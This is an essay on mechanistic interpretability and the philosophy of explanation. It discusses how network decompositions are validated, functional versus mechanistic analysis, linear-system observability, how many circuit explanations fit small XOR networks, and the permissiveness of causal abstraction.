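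Goodfire, the company behind the adversarial method, proposes testing the parts by intervention. If they cleanly isolate the model's true mechanisms, they should allow targeted edits. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this by swapping the directions that two pairs of parts write. The model then answered "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. They had not trained the parts to allow such swaps, so the result is good evidence that the parts do what they seem to do.

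Bushnaq and colleagues got less impressive results when they edited a part to make the model finish emoticons with the letter "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, although they had chosen a case that looked easy for their method. Even a clean edit shows only that one division of the weights is useful, since a different division might allow an equally clean edit.

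### What would favour each side

The case for one set of parts would be much stronger if different methods converged on it. Agreement between two runs of the same method is limited evidence, because both runs use the same penalties. Two sparse autoencoders could both learn a latent for blue squares simply because the penalty favours combinations. Stronger evidence would be methods based on weights and methods based on activations finding the same parts, or parts that differed only in how finely they divided the model. Wimsatt asks for this kind of robustness.

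A general decomposition should also be useful for tasks that nobody considered when making it. To test this, researchers could take a new task, select the relevant parts from the general list, and predict the effects of removing or editing those parts. They could then compare these predictions with those from a decomposition made for that task alone. If the general decomposition did about as well with a similar number of parts, researchers would have little reason to make a new one for each function.

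The opposite result would support the view that parts depend on the question. Two general decompositions would also support it if they compressed the network equally well and predicted the effects of the same interventions, but their parts cut across each other. The low agreement between runs of the adversarial method may be an early sign that such decompositions exist, although nobody has shown that the runs are equally good at prediction and editing.

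Vigouroux and Sharkey made a small comparison of this kind in the four-layer model. They decomposed it for the numpy and pandas prompts together and got 77 parts, 69 of which closely matched parts they had found using one prompt at a time. Of the 69, 18 matched only numpy parts, 19 matched only pandas parts, and 32 matched parts for both. This is roughly what one would expect if each prompt used a selection from one list of parts. But the prompts are two nearly identical lines of Python. A much harder test would be to decompose the model separately for CSS, Python and English and see whether the parts still fit together.

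## What a functional decomposition leaves open about the mechanism

Suppose someone decomposes a language model to explain how it handles CSS, and later finds that the parts don't fit together with the parts for English. The first decomposition may still be correct, because it covered only CSS.

A decomposition that explains a function F is a claim that certain parts, organised in a certain way, produce F under certain conditions. For example, one might explain how a house stays at 20 degrees in winter by citing a thermostat that switches on a boiler when the house is too cold, the boiler, and a pump that pushes the hot water through radiators. This explanation would be false if the pump had seized up years ago and the hot water rose through the pipes without it, because the pump wouldn't be a component. The claim is also limited to certain conditions, since the same parts can't keep the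 house at 20 degrees in a heatwave.

The parts identified by a functional decomposition may not be physically separate. One chip may run both the thermostat and the pump, and in the two-unit network, the component for the first number spanned both units. The parts may also serve other functions, as when the boiler heats the bathwater too. A different function may involve different parts, as with the car's fuel tank and wipers.

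Other divisions may account for the same function. One could divide the heating into an upstairs loop and a downstairs loop, each with its own pipes and radiators. This division is compatible with the first and more useful for finding out why the bedrooms are cold. But decompositions can also conflict. Suppose someone thinks instead that the boiler runs all day and the thermostat opens and closes a valve. At most one of these accounts is true of this house, and we can't tell which from knowing that it stays at 20 degrees.

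### Is a functional analysis unfinished?

Philosophers of psychology disagree about how much this matters. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, hold that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out some of the structure, and that filling in the missing structure turns it into a full mechanistic explanation.

In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis separates three claims in this position: that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are the same kind of explanation, that functional analysis is a form of mechanistic explanation, and that a functional analysis is unsatisfactory as it stands. One could accept the first two and reject the third, just as one can agree that a street plan is a kind of map without thinking that it needs contour lines.

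In *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, Barrett attributes the older view mainly to Cummins and Jerry Fodor. This view sharply distinguishes functional analysis from mechanistic explanation, because a psychologist can analyse a capacity without specifying any structures. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins held that a complete explanation needs two independent stages: analysing a capacity, and then showing how a real system carries it out. For colour vision, the first stage might identify three different responses to light, and the second would find the three kinds of cone cell that produce them. However, Cummins's formula for functions doesn't require each simpler capacity to have its own part.

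Daniel Weiskopf defends the independence of psychology more directly in *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*. He points out that moving the parts of a mechanism even slightly can stop it from working, whereas the layout of a psychological model needn't match any layout in the brain. Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, for instance, has separate components for speech sounds and for images. It defines them by what they do, so it doesn't depend on where they are in the brain.

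Shapiro (2017), in *Mechanism or Bust*, uses an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1969, in which participants saw a list of numbers and then said whether a test number had been on it. "Yes" and "no" answers took equally long. If participants had stopped at a match, "no" answers would have taken longer, because with a list of five they would have checked all five entries when the number was missing but only three on average when it was there. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before answering. Shapiro thinks this conclusion fully explains the equal times, even though it doesn't mention neurons.

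Sternberg's explanation does seem to answer that question, if it is true, but the equal times alone can't establish that the brain makes one comparison after another. A brain that compared the test number with every entry at once, and always waited for the slowest comparison, would also take equally long whether or not the number was on the list.

Sternberg's explanation could be correct even if no part of the brain is a comparator and each comparison involves thousands of scattered cells that also do other things. Weiskopf is therefore right that a psychological component needn't correspond to a compact piece of tissue. But the cells would still have to make the comparisons one after another. If recordings showed the comparisons happening all at once, the explanation would be wrong, however well it predicted the times. So Piccinini and Craver are also right that a functional analysis is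 constrained by structure, as long as "structure" can include a pattern of activity spread over many parts. Whether the analysis is also incomplete depends on the question. It may be enough to explain why the times are equal, but predicting how a stroke would change them requires knowing where the cells are.

In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) reaches a similar compromise. She grants that we can leave out structure when we ask why one thing happened rather than another, or when we explain a type of behaviour that different structures could produce. But she defends Piccinini and Craver's argument when we explain everything that made a difference to one person's behaviour on one occasion.

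Rumana thinks the rest of the dispute depends on what a task is. If a task is just whatever a mechanism does, functional analysis adds nothing of its own. But a task could also be a situation that makes some responses correct and others incorrect, whatever happens inside the participant. In Sternberg's experiment, "yes" is correct when the number was on the list, and no fact about neurons makes it correct. If tasks are like this, a functional analysis contains something that a description of the mechanism doesn't.

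### The same outputs from different parts

A second two-unit network shows exactly how much a function can leave open. The original network computed h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2. The new one only copies its inputs:

k1 = x1

k2 = x2

Its three readouts are

A = k1 + k2

B = k1

C = k1² − k2²

For every pair of inputs, these give the same sum, first number and difference of squares as before, so nobody could distinguish the networks from their inputs and outputs alone. The table shows the effect of zeroing a unit when the inputs are 3 and 1.

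| Readout | Either network intact | Old, h2 zeroed | Old, h1 zeroed | New, k2 zeroed | New, k1 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sum) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B (first number) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C (difference of squares) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −1 |

In the old network, the sum needs one unit and the first number needs both. In the new network, the sum needs both and the first number needs one. Readout C needs both units in both networks. In the old network, the effect on C of changing one unit depends on the value of the other, but in the new one, raising k1 from 3 to 4 adds 7 to C whatever the value of k2.

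For the sum, the new network only moves the boundary between the units and the readout, because both networks add the two inputs once and the new one does it later. For C, the two networks use different operations. The old one adds, subtracts and multiplies, while the new one squares each number and then subtracts.

If someone explains C by saying that the system finds the sum and the difference and then multiplies them, the explanation predicts every output of both networks. It describes the old network's steps correctly but seems to be wrong about the new network's. That supports Piccinini and Craver's view that such analyses must fit the system's structure, although whether this one is wrong about the new network depends on what counts as a part.

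### Tanks and gauges

These networks compute their output in one go. The output of a system that changes over time may reveal more, because a hidden part can affect it later. Control engineers call a system observable if one can work out the values of all its internal variables by watching its output for long enough.

Suppose tank P loses a tenth of its water every minute and tank Q loses half. If p and q are the amounts now, and p′ and q′ the amounts a minute later,

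p′ = 0.9p

q′ = 0.5q

If the only gauge shows p, then q is unobservable. Tank Q could hold one litre or a thousand, and the readings would be the same. But if the gauge shows the average of the two, two readings are enough. Call them y0 and y1:

y0 = (p + q) / 2

y1 = (0.9p + 0.5q) / 2

Solving these equations gives p = 5y1 − 2.5y0 and q = 4.5y0 − 5y1. For example, readings of 7 and 5.5 litres mean that the tanks started with 10 and 4 litres. This works only because the tanks drain at different rates. If both lost a tenth of their contents each minute, the second reading would always be nine-tenths of the first and would add no information.

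How much the behaviour reveals about the inside therefore depends on which output one is explaining. But the calculation also assumed that there were two separate tanks with known rates. Consider another system, in which a pipe connects tanks S and D. Each minute, each tank keeps 70% of its water, passes 20% to the other and leaks 10%:

s′ = 0.7s + 0.2d

d′ = 0.2s + 0.7d

This time the gauge shows only s. Someone pours a litre into each of the separate tanks in the first system and a litre into S in the second.

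| Minute | Separate tanks (p, q) | Connected tanks (s, d) | Reading on either gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.25 | 0.53, 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.729, 0.125 | 0.427, 0.302 | 0.427 |

The two systems will always give the same readings, even if more water is later added to both in the same way, because each system is the other written in different variables, with p always equal to s + d and q always equal to s − d.

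A standard theorem of control theory, which goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work in the 1960s, says that this is the only kind of difference possible between such systems, provided they have no superfluous variables. A linear system with internal variables z, input u and output y has the form

z′ = Mz + Nu

y = Rz

where M, N and R are matrices. The system is minimal if no system with fewer internal variables responds to inputs in the same way. If two minimal systems, starting empty, give the same output for every sequence of inputs, then some invertible matrix T turns the variables of one into the variables of the other. The second system's matrices are TMT⁻¹, TN and RT⁻¹. Conversely, any invertible T produces another system with the same behaviour.

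Under the theorem, the behaviour determines the number of variables and the rates of 0.9 and 0.5. Neither of the connected tanks drains at those rates, but their total and their difference do. The behaviour doesn't determine whether there is a pipe, or whether the input goes into one tank or two. A mathematician may prefer p and q for both systems because they don't affect each other, but someone repairing the pipe needs s and d.

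The theorem also assumes that the systems are minimal, but real ones, such as a body with a spare kidney, often aren't. If the only gauge is on p, tank Q is also superfluous, and no one could tell from the readings that it exists.

Linear systems are unusually well behaved. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) considers a more general case, in which hidden factors are observed only through their effects on other variables. The factors' mechanisms can then be recovered only up to a relabelling of the factors' values. Restricting this to simple relabellings, such as stretching and shifting the scale, requires extra assumptions.

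### Counting explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit a single trained network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They asked which logic gates the network used and where those gates were.

One way to answer is to look for circuits first. The researchers tested every possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that matched its activity. Each circuit allowed about 536 complete labellings on average, for a total of 45,543 across the 85 circuits.

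The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could carry out its steps. The researchers tested each match with interchange interventions. They replaced the chosen neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

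Not all of the 45,543 labellings are serious alternatives to one another, as another XOR network from Méloux and colleagues shows. Two neurons in its first layer compute "not both" and "neither". Méloux and colleagues list two possible labels for a neuron in the next layer, OR and a copy of "not both". Both labels give the same output for every input to the network, because "not both" is true whenever "neither" is.

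| Inputs to the network | "Not both" | "Neither" | If the next neuron is OR | If it copies "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The labels disagree only in the last row, where both inputs would have to be on and off at once. An experimenter could force the first two neurons into that state and see what the third one does. The result would be a fact about the mechanism but would have no bearing on how the network computes XOR in normal use. Other labellings differ only in the threshold between 0 and 1 for a neuron that takes several values. Even if one ignores such cases, there are still different circuits and different places for the same algorithm.

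The number of explanations increased as the networks grew. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations by the first method and 8 by the second. With five, it had 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one by the second. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

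When a network was trained to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate, up to four. This may be because computing more gates leaves fewer spare neurons. All these networks are tiny, though, and nobody knows how the counts would change in a language model.

One response is that this doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets us predict and control the network. Physicists don't mind that classical mechanics has both a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues instead that a network has a unique ideal explanation. On this account, an explanation should give the same outputs as the network, and its intermediate values should closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. That would distinguish the two-unit networks, because for inputs of 3 and 1, one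 has activations of 4 and 2 and the other has activations of 3 and 1. But the intermediate values of an algorithm are often things like "the two shapes are the same", which can't be compared with activations without first deciding how to translate between them.

### Causal abstraction and its limits

Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a translation is acceptable. Roughly, an algorithm H is an abstraction of a network L if interventions on both have the same effect. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate each intervention i on the network into one on the algorithm. Then, for every intervention that has a translation,

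τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

This requires more than interchange tests usually check. Those tests compare only the final outputs, so they can miss an incorrect intermediate step, and they don't disturb the parts that the explanation leaves out. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on systems whose correct explanations they knew, including a gas, a predator and its prey, and the 6502 chip. They also built six pairs of correct and subtly incorrect explanations. Only their own type of score, which intervenes on several parts at once and adds noise to the supposedly irrelevant parts, detected the error in all six. Without the noise, their score missed two of the errors. The standard interchange test missed four.

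About 30 interventions were usually enough, but rare errors took longer to find. In one test, the incorrect explanation was wrong only when the first item in a list was the smallest. That happens one time in ten for a list of ten, and detecting the error reliably took about 25 interventions. This score can rule out a proposed explanation, but it can't show that a correct one is unique. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived translation could still pass.

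The two-unit networks show why the translation matters. Suppose the mixtures k1 + k2 and k1 − k2 are treated as parts of the new network. For inputs of 3 and 1, they equal 4 and 2. Raising the first mixture to 5 while holding the second at 2 means setting k1 to 3.5 and k2 to 1.5, so C becomes 12.25 − 2.25 = 10, which equals 5 × 2. If mixtures count as parts, then as far as any intervention can show, the new network finds the sum and the difference and multiplies them.

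Many researchers expect networks to store information in mixtures of units. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that two matching pairs, or two mismatched ones, count as "same". An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't find these steps in sets of neurons, but they found them after rotating the activations so that each new variable was a mixture of neurons.

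More complicated translations are harder to accept. Suppose a layer copies two binary inputs, a and b. One can describe its state by a and b, or by a and e, where e is 1 if the inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't. No information is lost, since a and e together determine b. If a is 1, changing e from 1 to 0 means changing b from 1 to 0, and the rest of the network will respond as if the inputs were unequal. So e passes the test for a part that represents equality, even though the layer only copies its inputs and doesn't compare them.

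Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on the translation between a network's internal states and an algorithm's, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to any output, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps. The translation can then carry out the algorithm itself and pick whichever internal state makes the network give the right answer.

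They also showed that such translations can be learned. For the task with two pairs of objects, they trained flexible, non-linear translations for small networks. These got more than 80% of interchange interventions right, even when the network itself was untrained. For the Mary and John sentences, they matched a simple algorithm perfectly to untrained language models, which can't complete the sentences.

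Rotations and similar linear translations were less permissive. For a language model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and they improved roughly in step with its performance. This suggests that they reveal something about the model. But their match scores were sometimes higher than the model's score on the task, so even linear translations may have supplied part of the computation themselves. The researchers also found no principled reason to consider only linear translations, and some small networks do seem to store information non-linearly.

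Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that implementing an algorithm is a weaker claim than people thought. They find it hard to see what an explanation of one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time could offer beyond a causal abstraction. But we usually want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't tried, and a contrived translation is little help with that. Sutter and colleagues' translation for the Mary and John sentences failed when they tested it on names it hadn't seen in training.

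Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can judge pairs of shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up or down, provided the child can tell them apart. If it fails on arrows, the part that seemed to represent sameness represented, at best, sameness of faces. Testing on arrows broadens the function to be explained, so some explanations that fitted the shapes and faces will no longer fit.
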